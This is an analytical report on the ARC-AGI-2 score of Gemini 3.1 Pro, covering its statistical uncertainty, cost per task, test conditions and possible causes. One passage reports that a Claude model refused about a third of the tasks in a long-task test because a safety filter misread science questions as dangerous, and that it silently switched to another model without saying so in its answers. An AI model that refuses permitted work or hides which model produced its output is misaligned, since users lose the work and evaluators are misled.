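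Staff and board members must disclose any personal interest in a lab whose models the Foundation tests, including shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs. They take no part in decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. The wording doesn't clearly cover an interest in a competitor of the tested labs. This matters because the donor page lists both founders, Chollet and Knoop, as also belonging to Ndea, one of the supporting labs. But if that interest affected their judgement, they would have more reason to make Google's model look worse than better.

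The Foundation has also criticised Google while accepting its money. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that a Gemini 3 model's reasoning strongly suggested its training data included plenty of ARC data. Because this was awkward to publish about a donor, it is better evidence of independence than the policy's assurances.

An academic panel provides some outside oversight. In November 2025 it had four members: Todd Gureckis of New York University, Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia. ARC Prize said the panel would audit the testing process and that it expected to add more members soon. A year later the policy lists three members, without Van den Broeck, and describes their work as a "high-level review" of the methods. They do not check every result, so the panel's approval of the procedure doesn't mean anyone outside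 the Foundation checked the 77.1%.

### What the Foundation cannot see

The Foundation controls what it sends to a company's API but can't see what happens there. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the API a "blackbox" and notes that a model could be using its own tools behind it. For example, a company could let the model run code, or generate several answers and return the best. The score would still describe the product fairly, because customers would get the same service, but it would be a less accurate measure of what the model can do by reasoning alone.

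Evaluators cannot always be certain even of which model produced an answer. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks when other evaluators gave it Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the system switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through these tasks and recorded the change in a separate log, not in the response. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would therefore have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The switch happened because a safety filter mistook science questions for dangerous ones, and ARC's coloured grids would probably not trigger it.

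It's also unclear whether the Foundation tested the same version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that Google released. Google announced the 77.1% on the day of the release, so the Foundation must have tested the model before the public could use it. Companies can change a model between an early test and its release, and the Foundation sometimes plans for this. For one system, it lists provisional costs on its leaderboard and notes that it will test the model again after release. But its policy doesn't require a second test in every case.

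Verification doesn't guarantee identical conditions for all companies either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a later dispute in which OpenAI argued that its model did better on ARC-AGI-3 with two additional settings. Chollet agreed that companies could use general settings available to all their customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" but found it acceptable as long as the Foundation reported the settings and the cost. Much of the discussion concerned how a model manages the history of a long game, which should matter less for Gemini's score because an ARC-AGI-2 task fits into a single request.

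The largest gap is that the policy does not require a company to disclose what it trained a model on. This information is sometimes public anyway. For example, in the December 2024 statement that Willison quotes, Chollet said that o3 had been trained on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The Foundation publishes those tasks for training, so this was not cheating. The Foundation can remove results and exclude a company that targets its hidden tasks, but it would first have to detect the targeting.

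A company can also prepare for the test without seeing any hidden tasks, so neither secrecy nor zero data retention prevents this. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the method. A developer asks a model to invent and solve new puzzles in the ARC style, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The developer then repeats the cycle with the improved model, and the number of practice puzzles can grow into the millions. Eventually most of the hidden tasks will resemble something the model has practised, because the designers made them to the same pattern as the public ones.

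The Foundation believes something like this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, partly because a Gemini 3 model used the test's usual colour names without being told them. Chollet and colleagues could not determine whether companies did this deliberately or by accident, or how many points it added to their scores.

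## Is the lead larger than chance and test settings could produce?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain over Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be luck, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 may not be. *Gemini Takes the Lead* describes Gemini's score as "well above" that of Opus 4.6, but the gap of 8.3 percentage points is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 11 points for such a gap on a test of 120 tasks.

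### How much 120 puzzles can settle

The hidden tasks are a sample of all the puzzles that the designers could have made. Suppose a model can solve exactly 77.1% of puzzles of this kind. One set of 120 might happen to suit it and another might not, so its score would vary from set to set. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If tasks are independent draws, it equals the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro:

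√(0.771 × 0.229 / 120) ≈ 0.038

The standard error of Gemini's 77.1% score is 3.8 percentage points, or between four and five tasks. A score falls within two standard errors of the model's true rate about 95% of the time, so Gemini's true rate was probably between 70% and 85%.

The formula assumes that a model either solves a task or fails it. Partial credit makes scores only slightly less variable, since 68% of the tasks that Chollet and colleagues tested on people had just one test input.

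The gap between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores could be off, and in opposite directions. The gap's standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Opus 4.6's standard error is 4.2 points, and combining it with Gemini 3.1 Pro's gives 5.7 points for the gap. By convention, researchers want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

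| Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors | Odds of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 | about 1 in 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 | 3.2 | less than 1 in 500 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.2 | 4.1 | less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 8.1 | practically zero |

The last column gives the probability that two equally good models would score at least as far apart as these did. On these figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly better than GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.6 and its own predecessor. Its lead over Opus 4.6 was 8.3 points, with a 95% range from 3 points behind to 19 points ahead. That lead would have reached two standard errors on a test of about 220 tasks.

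Gemini also led Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1, by 98% to 94%. That lead is no more conclusive by itself than the one on ARC-AGI-2, but it comes from different puzzles, so Gemini probably was the better model on these tests. Its ARC-AGI-2 lead is probably a little inflated, though, because Google's announcement featured the test on which Gemini did especially well against its rivals, and luck usually contributes to the best of many results.

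Many of the later leads are even less secure. For example, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon differed by two tasks in ARC Prize's November results, a gap of about 0.6 standard errors.

### Comparing the models puzzle by puzzle

All the models received the same tasks, and models of similar ability tend to fail on the same ones. The calculation above does not account for this overlap, because it treats the models as if each had taken a different test. A paired comparison does, by using only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed.

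Gemini solved the equivalent of ten more tasks than Opus 4.6. If the two models differed on only 20 tasks, Gemini must have solved 15 of them and Opus 5. Twenty coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the lead would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If they differed on 40 tasks, the split would be 25 to 15. Forty coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven 15% of the time, so the lead would not pass.

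The number of tasks on which Gemini and Opus 4.6 differed is unknown but can be estimated. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on many tests. On most tests, the paired standard error of the gap between two models was about the same as the standard error of a single score. If that holds for Gemini and Opus 4.6, the standard error of their gap would be about 4 points, which corresponds to differing on about 24 tasks.

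The lead of 8.3 points would then be just over two standard errors. With Opus 4.6's score at high effort instead of max, the lead would be 7.9 points, just under two standard errors. The two leads differ by only about half a task, so the question is not settled. Wang also found exceptions to the rule, so ARC-AGI-2 may not follow it.

A paired comparison needs each model's result on each task. ARC Prize publishes these only for the public tasks. Stanford AIMS's *ARC-AGI*, an online database, has collected them for 80 test-takers across both versions of the test. There seems to be no published paired comparison of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, and one based on the public tasks could be biased, because those tasks may have appeared more in one model's training data than in the other's.

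In ARC Prize's results for Claude Opus 5, for example, the model solved eight of the 120 public tasks only at max effort and three only at high effort, and it failed three at both. Max effort was five tasks ahead, but if the two settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The settings differed on 11 tasks even though they used the same model and each solved over 90% of the set. Two models from different companies, with scores around 70% and 77%, could easily differ on more than 20.

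*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores, and paired differences when they compare models. Google's table includes neither standard errors nor paired differences.

### What a second run might have shown

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so its results don't show how much Gemini 3.1 Pro's score varies between runs. Wang calls this variation prediction noise, and calls the variation that comes from the choice of questions data noise. The standard error above includes both.

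Nguyen and Trinh measured prediction noise on the semi-private set. They did 27 runs of a system built on a small open model, testing several versions and changing nothing between repeats of the same version. A version's scores typically varied by 1.9 points around their average. One version, run five times, scored between 27.8% and 34.4%, a range of eight tasks.

A model's score can change little between runs even when its results on many tasks change. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how models acquire skills on ARC puzzles, gave GPT-5.4 the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 twice. The model passed 185 tasks on one run and 188 on the other, but only 146 on both, so the result changed between runs for 81 tasks, about a fifth of the set. If results changed at the same rate on a 120-task test, a model's score would typically vary by about 2.9 points from run to run. However, GPT-5.4 passed fewer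 than half the tasks, and a model that solves most of them may vary less.

Gemini models' scores seem to vary less across repeated runs, at least when software refines their solutions. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes ten repeated runs of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the public tasks, using such a procedure. With the procedure's two main settings at 8 and 10, scores typically varied by only 0.7 points. Lower settings gave less stable results, so scores probably vary more when a model works without this help.

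If the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 each varied by 1.9 to 2.9 points, the gap between them would vary by about 2.7 to 4.1. Gemini's 8.3-point lead is two to three times that, so it would probably have led again if both models had retaken the same 120 tasks. A lead on 120 new tasks is less certain, because the choice of tasks would also affect the scores.

Repeated runs would have helped with both questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. When models solve about half of them, two models must score about 11 points apart to pass the usual threshold if the comparison ignores that they answered the same questions. Comparing their results question by question reduces this gap to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. With that precision, a true lead of 8 points on ARC-AGI-2 would have been easy to confirm,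 but the Foundation would have had to pay for every run and send its hidden tasks to the companies more often.

### How much the effort setting matters

Effort settings can change a score by more than Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 62.2% at low effort to 72.1% at high, a gain of about twelve tasks. All but half a task of that gain came between low and medium. ARC Prize reported a similar pattern on ARC-AGI-1, where the model's score rose from 88.0% at low to 91.5% at medium and then by half a point at each further level. The Foundation's leaderboard notes describe this levelling off as typical.

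Comparing one company's "high" with another's "max" therefore distorts the result little if both models are on the flat part of the curve, but a lot if one is still on the steep part. The setting names alone don't show where a model is on the curve. "High" was the second-highest of four levels for Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, and the second-highest of five for GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. A table with every model at "high" would have looked more consistent than Google's, but it would have compared Gemini's top setting with its rivals' second-highest.

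Opus 4.6 scored nearly the same at its high and max settings, so choosing the other setting would not have closed the gap with Gemini. A larger allowance of thinking tokens might have closed it, since the model used all it was given. GPT-5.2 was already at its highest setting.

A setting also doesn't fix how much a model thinks. Opus 4.6 adjusts its thinking to each prompt, and the effort level only changes how much it tends to think. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that Gemini models treated limits on their thinking as "very loose guidelines", while Claude models kept to them more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.8% on ARC-AGI-2 without a stated limit and 3.4% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, at almost the same cost per task, so the limit can hardly have shortened its thinking much.

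More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a model's score, and the software around the model can matter more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on this newer, game-based test, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max with the Foundation's standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own method for preserving the model's earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. ARC-AGI-2 leaves less room for such effects because each task is a single request.

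ARC Prize wrote in the 2025 article that "naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." It argued that developers should always report cost alongside the score because they can raise accuracy by using more computation.

### Did reasoning performance more than double?

Google's claim of "more than double the reasoning performance" compares the two models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 2.5 times as many tasks as Gemini 3 Pro. Google could equally have compared failure rates, which fell from 68.9% to 22.9%, and called the new model three times as reliable. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, so the new model solved 1.3 times as many tasks and failed about one-twelfth as many.

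These ratios depend on which puzzles are in the test. If the Foundation added 120 easy puzzles that both models could solve, their ARC-AGI-2 scores would become about 66% and 89%, and the new model's score would be less than double the old one's. If it added 120 puzzles that neither could solve, the score would still rise 2.5-fold, but failures would fall by only about a quarter. The models would be the same in each case, so neither ratio can measure how well they reason.

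Even as a claim about scores on this kind of puzzle, "more than double" is slightly uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% has a standard error of 4.2 points, and a small change in the lower score changes the ratio a good deal. If the two results are independent, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.9 to 3.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro is certainly much better at these puzzles and probably solves more than twice as many.

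## What did each puzzle cost to solve?

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.96 per task on ARC-AGI-2 and $0.52 per task on ARC-AGI-1, according to a statement from ARC Prize that thezvi reproduces. Its ARC-AGI-2 cost was about half that of GPT-5.2, which scored 24 points lower, and less than a tenth that of Google's Deep Think, which scored 7.5 points higher.

The Foundation calculates the cost per task by adding up the retail price of all the tokens in a run and dividing by the number of tasks. Failed tasks count as much as solved ones, so a model that uses many tokens on tasks it fails looks expensive.

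### How many tokens $0.96 buys

Google charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as long as the prompt is no longer than 200,000 tokens. The output price also covers thinking. A task that cost $0.96 therefore used at most 80,000 output tokens:

$0.96 ÷ $12 × 1,000,000 = 80,000

The real number is slightly lower because the prompts also cost money. An average prompt of 8,000 characters would cost only 1.6 cents even if every character were a separate token.

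The 80,000 tokens also have to cover two attempts, and some tasks have more than one test input. If the hidden tasks have as many test inputs as the public ones (172 for 120 tasks), and the model made each attempt in a separate request, each task would have taken almost three requests on average. The prompts would have cost about 5 cents per task, leaving about 76,000 output tokens, or 27,000 per attempt. The largest answer grid has 900 cells, so nearly all the money went to thinking.

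The whole run of 120 tasks cost about $115, just over 1% of the Foundation's $10,000 limit. Ten runs would have cost about $1,150, so money was hardly an obstacle to repeating the test to get a more precise score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.52 per task on ARC-AGI-1, which is enough for at most 43,000 output tokens. It cost almost twice as much per task on ARC-AGI-2, while people take about ten times as long on an ARC-AGI-2 task as on an ARC-AGI-1 task.

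Google's earlier models cost nearly the same per task. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *which ai reasoning model is best* listed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.813 per task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% in November for $0.81, according to ARC Prize (2025). Google's list price per million output tokens is $10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $12 for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so the three models used at most 81,000, 68,000 and 80,000 output tokens per task, respectively. Google evidently didn't raise the score from 3.8% to 77.1% by letting its models write more. However, each token may have taken more computing than its price suggests, since a company can absorb extra computing costs without raising its prices.

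### The cost-performance frontier in February 2026

The table below lists the cost per task of the main systems on ARC-AGI-2 when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. Poetiq's system is software that makes Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. NVARC is the team that won the 2025 prize competition. The last column shows the average cost of a correct solution, which is the cost per task divided by the score.

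| System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | about $13 | about $16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29.00 |
| Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | about $30 | about $56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| NVARC (private set) | 24.0% | $0.20 | $0.83 |

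ARC Prize reports the cost per puzzle for Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq and NVARC. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports $1.90 for GPT-5.2.

A system is on the cost-performance frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other system scores at least as well for less money. Among the systems in the table, NVARC, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think were on it. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro, Opus 4.5 and Poetiq's system were not, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher and cost less than all four. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, cost 16 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro and solved the equivalent of 27 fewer tasks.

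Gemini 3 Pro was only technically on the frontier, since choosing it over Gemini 3.1 Pro would have saved 15 cents per task but lowered the score by 46 points. A small, cheap model missing from the table could have pushed Gemini 3 Pro or NVARC off the frontier. To displace Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model would have had to score at least 77.1% for less than a dollar per task.

Claude Opus 4.6, the closest rival by score, also cost more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thezvi puts its score in the mid-60s at a modestly higher cost. Both scores Anthropic published were higher, so Thezvi may be describing a run at a lower effort setting, and the 68.8% run may have cost more.

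Two other figures suggest that Opus 4.6 cost around $3 per task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that running the Intelligence Index, a collection of ten tests, cost $892 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,486 for Opus 4.6 at max effort, or 2.8 times as much. The same ratio on ARC-AGI-2 would put Opus 4.6 at about $2.70 per task. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.6, cost $2.74 per task for a score of 72.1%, and $1.68 at low effort for 62.2%. So even in June, the newer Opus cost nearly three times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored five points lower.

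A system on the frontier is good value only if its extra correct answers are worth the extra cost. A full run of Deep Think cost about $1,500 more than a run of Gemini 3.1 Pro and solved the equivalent of nine more tasks, or about $165 for each extra task.

### How far the cost of ARC-AGI-1 had fallen

The price of a good score on the older test had been falling quickly since December 2024, when the o3 preview scored 76% and 88%. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the 76% score cost $200 per task. OpenAI spent a hundred times as much per task to reach 88%.

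The Foundation's estimate for o3 had evidently risen since the first announcement. In December 2024, Chollet reported that the lower score was achieved within the $10,000 limit. At $200 per task, that limit would cover only 50 tasks, and the hidden set probably had 100. The model was a preview in private testing and had no retail price, so the Foundation had to infer one. A note on ARC Prize's leaderboard, probably about this model, mentions an estimate based on the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* gives only a lower bound for the cost of the higher score, "over $1K" per task.

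| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, less computing | 76% | about $200 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | 88% | about $20,000 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $0.02 |

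In eleven months, the cost of scoring around 75% fell about 400-fold, as did the cost of scoring around 88%. The second comparison is weaker because the Deep Think figure is also an estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro then cost about the same as Gemini 3 Pro but solved nearly all the tasks. By July 2026, DeepSeek's model could match the preview's higher score for two cents per task. That is a millionfold drop if the preview cost $20,000 per task, or a 50,000-fold drop if it cost only $1,000.

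Cheaper computing can't account for all of this. Newer models may also need less thinking because they have practised on similar puzzles. Developers pay for that practice during training, so the cost of the test doesn't include it. A model that had practised this way would solve the tasks cheaply even if it were no better than o3 at working out an unfamiliar rule.

### What a score of 77% costs now

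A score of 77% on ARC-AGI-2 probably costs between 10 and 15 cents per task today. This estimate is based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, an open-weight model that ARC Prize lists at 78.1% in October 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists its price in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* as $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The output price is a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

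If the DeepSeek model produced 80,000 tokens per task, as Gemini may have done, it would cost about 10 cents per task. It may well produce more, because it used 210 million tokens on Artificial Analysis's tests, against a median of 140 million for comparable models. With 50% more tokens, the cost would be about 14 cents. The DeepSeek model would need 800,000 output tokens per task, ten times Gemini's maximum, to cost as much as Gemini did in February.

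Its predecessor from July scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at max effort for $0.04 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. It beat GPT-5.2, one of the best standard models in February, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Even at low effort, the July model scored 46.0%, well above Gemini 3 Pro.

The prize competition provides similar evidence. The Foundation gives competitors a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set in the results released on 4 December, and that the best system scored 91.25%. If the $50 budget still applied, these systems beat Gemini's February score for less than half its cost. The comparison isn't exact, because the competition counts only the cost of computing, while Google's price also has to cover its other expenses and any profit. The teams also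 built their systems for these puzzles, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro is a general product.

### Why the Foundation counts cost

ARC Prize plots scores against cost on its leaderboard because it holds that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Brute force succeeded on ARC-AGI-1, so readers need the cost as well as the score to tell whether a solver saw the rule quickly or tried nearly everything.

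ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a goal of 85% accuracy within limits on computing, so efficiency is a condition of winning. When announcing the 2025 results, the Foundation said that the remaining gap in accuracy was mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the gap in efficiency still needed "science and ideas". Gemini's result two months later fits the claim about accuracy. It is harder to reconcile with the claim about efficiency, since the score more than doubled while the cost per task rose by less than a fifth. However, a low cost after heavy practice may not be the kind of efficiency the Foundation meant.

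Efficiency in Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. Cost per task instead reflects how much computing the model used once it had the puzzle. A model trained on a million similar puzzles could have the same cost per task as a model trained on none, even though the second would be far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

### What retail prices leave out

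Companies set their prices for commercial reasons, so the cost per task is an unreliable measure of how much computing a model used. Google sells Gemini 3.1 Pro tokens at half the standard price for batch processing and at 1.8 times the standard price for priority processing. The February run would have cost about $58 at the batch price and $207 at the priority price, for the same amount of computing.

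A price cut would also lower a model's measured cost without changing how it solves puzzles. Comparisons between companies are the least reliable, because one may sell tokens near cost while another charges a large margin. A small difference, such as that between GPT-5.2's $1.90 and Opus 4.5's $2.20, is therefore weak evidence of which model used more computing. The 16-fold difference between GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is harder to attribute to pricing alone. Retail prices are still useful because they are public, while companies rarely reveal how much computing a model uses. They also show what a customer would pay.

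### Are models cheaper than people?

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI now beats people on cost as well as ability. It compares GPT-5.2's $1.90 per task with the $5 bonus the Foundation paid its human testers for each task they solved.

Including the attendance fee of $115 to $150 makes people look even more expensive. The average tester solved about 20 test inputs, so if everyone attended once, the fee adds about $6 or $7 per solved input to the $5 bonus. The total is roughly $11 or $12, compared with $1.25 per solved task for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

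But the Foundation set its payments to attract people to a 90-minute session in a conference room. Someone hired to solve puzzles all day might cost much less. The Foundation gives two averages for the time a task takes, 2.7 minutes and 5 minutes. At $20 an hour, a task would cost $0.90 using the first and $1.67 using the second. Gemini's $0.96 lies between the two, and a modest change in the assumed wage would make either the person or the model cheaper.

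The costs per puzzle exclude preparation for both the model and the human testers. Google spent an undisclosed amount training Gemini 3.1 Pro before it attempted any hidden tasks, and the testers had years of schooling and everyday experience. Google can spread its training costs over billions of requests, so leaving them out is reasonable when comparing what customers pay, but misleading when comparing how efficiently the model and people learn.

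The Foundation's newer test, ARC-AGI-3, allows models and people to be compared by number of actions instead of cost. It counts the actions a solver takes to complete each level of a game, and ARC Prize treats this as a measure of how much experience the solver needed. ARC-AGI-2 has no equivalent measure, because people and models all receive the same few examples and the same two attempts.

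## What could explain a rise from 31% to 77% in three months?

Google has not explained the rise, so outsiders can only judge possible causes by what Google and the ARC Prize Foundation have published. The most likely cause is further training on problems whose answers a program can check, probably including puzzles much like ARC's. Longer thinking can account for only a few points, and there is little sign that the hidden tasks leaked.

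### What Google has disclosed about the training

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's design, training and tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the new model "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". It refers readers to the older model's card for the architecture, training data and data processing. It doesn't mention any change in training, so it doesn't explain what Google did between November and February.

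The older card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), lists broad categories of training data, including web pages, code, licensed material, data from Google's users and AI-generated text. Google also trained Gemini 3 Pro with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, which could draw on "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". The card doesn't name any datasets, and its description of the training data doesn't mention ARC.

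Google disclosed slightly more in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026), a document for the European Union that covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family. The company had obtained private datasets on subjects including scientific reasoning and mathematics, and had used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data. Later models in the family may therefore have learned from the output of earlier ones. The summary isn't detailed enough to show whether Google trained 3.1 Pro on puzzle solutions written by Gemini 3 Pro.

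VentureBeat inferred from the test results that reinforcement learning had played a central role. That is plausible, but Google has not said so.

### More thinking per puzzle

Models can often solve more puzzles by thinking for longer. If that caused the rise, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have used far more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro. Google launched it at the same token prices, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes, so the ratio of the two models' costs per task is close to the ratio of the tokens they used:

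ARC-AGI-2: $0.96 ÷ $0.81 ≈ 1.19

ARC-AGI-1: $0.52 ÷ $0.493 ≈ 1.05

The new model used about 19% more tokens on ARC-AGI-2 and 5% more on ARC-AGI-1. Leaving out the prompts, which use the same number of tokens for both models, raises the ARC-AGI-2 increase only to about 20%.

Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much 20% more thinking would raise the score. In November, Deep Think scored 14 points more than Gemini 3 Pro but cost about 95 times as much per task, going by the price in TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). That is about two points for each doubling of the cost, so 20% more thinking would add roughly half a point. Claude Opus 4.8 gained more from extra thinking. It scored ten points higher at high effort than at low effort and cost 63% more. At that rate, 20% more thinking would add three to four points. Either way, more than 40 of Gemini's 46 points need another explanation.

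When Deep Think scored 45.1% in November, it could also write and run programs while it worked. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* describes the score as "with code execution". Even with that help and a far larger budget, Deep Think scored 32 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in February.

Deep Think's own score then rose to 84.6% with the February version. *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), by the AI company Imbue, lists that version at $13.62 per task, less than a fifth of the November price.

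A model's price may not reflect all the computing it uses, such as additional attempts in the background. But it seems unlikely that the model needs more computing per token, since Google refers readers to the older model card for the architecture.

### Poetiq's refinement loop

A startup called Poetiq had already raised Gemini 3 Pro's score in late 2025 without retraining the model. Its software, a refinement loop, repeatedly proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* summarises the cycle as "generate > critique > refine > verify". The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the model writes a program to solve each puzzle, and the software runs the program and has the model fix any errors.

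On task 00576224, the small tiling puzzle described earlier, the process might go like this:

1. The model guesses that the middle band contains the block rotated by a quarter-turn, and writes a program that does this.
2. The software runs the program on both examples. It gets example 2 right, but in example 1 it produces 4 7 over 3 9 where the grid has 9 7 over 3 4.
3. The software shows the model which cells are wrong.
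4. The model tries mirroring the block instead, and the new program reproduces both examples.
5. The software runs that program on the test input and compares the result with those of other, independent runs. It submits the answers with the most agreement.

The loop works because every puzzle comes with solved examples, so the software can reject a rule that fails them without knowing the test answer. But a rule that fits every example can still be wrong. Imbue, which built a similar system, cites task 1ae2feb7, the puzzle with the red dividing line. In all the solved examples, the line is red and the pattern is to its left. One test input has a yellow line instead, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line fits every solved example but fails the test. Imbue therefore has a reasoning model judge how well each program suits the test inputs,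 and it slightly favours short programs with few fixed colours and numbers.

The Foundation verified Poetiq's system at 54% with Gemini 3 Pro, up from 31% for the model alone, at about 38 times the cost per task. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5. So the older Gemini model could solve many more of the puzzles when software made it check its work. Half of the later 46-point rise was therefore possible without new training.

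In a January 2026 paper, Chollet and colleagues predicted that companies would eventually build such loops into their own systems. Reasoning models already did something similar in their thinking. The paper quotes Claude Opus 4.5 partway through a puzzle: "I need to re-examine the box configuration". But a model that checks a rule this way has to work out the result itself, while Poetiq's software runs a program and gets a reliable answer.

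Google may have strengthened this habit in Gemini 3.1 Pro. VentureBeat reports that the model uses techniques from the Deep Think series, although Google's announcement says only that it is the "core intelligence" behind Deep Think. The token counts make it unlikely that Google simply put a loop like Poetiq's behind its API. That loop multiplied the cost by 38, whereas Gemini's cost rose by a fifth. Google could instead have trained the model to check its work efficiently, for example by having it learn from the successful parts of long Deep Think runs.

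Imbue also ran its own loop on newer models, using the public tasks. It raised Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 12 points left to gain, and the loop eliminated 59% of its failures, compared with 42% of Flash's. Running programs to check rules still helped Gemini 3.1 Pro a great deal, so its smaller gain in points doesn't show that it already did the same checking in its thinking.

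### Better training in reasoning

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts each problem many times. A program checks the final answers, and training then makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out the reasoning in advance. Habits such as testing a rule on every example before answering become more common because they lead to correct answers more often.

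If Google improved this kind of training, Gemini's scores should also have risen on other tests that require many steps, and risen less on tests of knowledge. Google's comparison table broadly shows this. The last column below gives the share of Gemini 3 Pro's failures that Gemini 3.1 Pro eliminated, which allows a fairer comparison with tests on which Gemini 3 Pro already did well.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Failures eliminated |
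|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 67% |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 59.2% | 85.9% | 65% |
| MCP Atlas (work with several tools) | 54.1% | 69.2% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 56.9% | 68.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to software) | 43.3% | 54.2% | 19% |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 91.8% | 92.6% | 10% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 56% | 59% | 7% |

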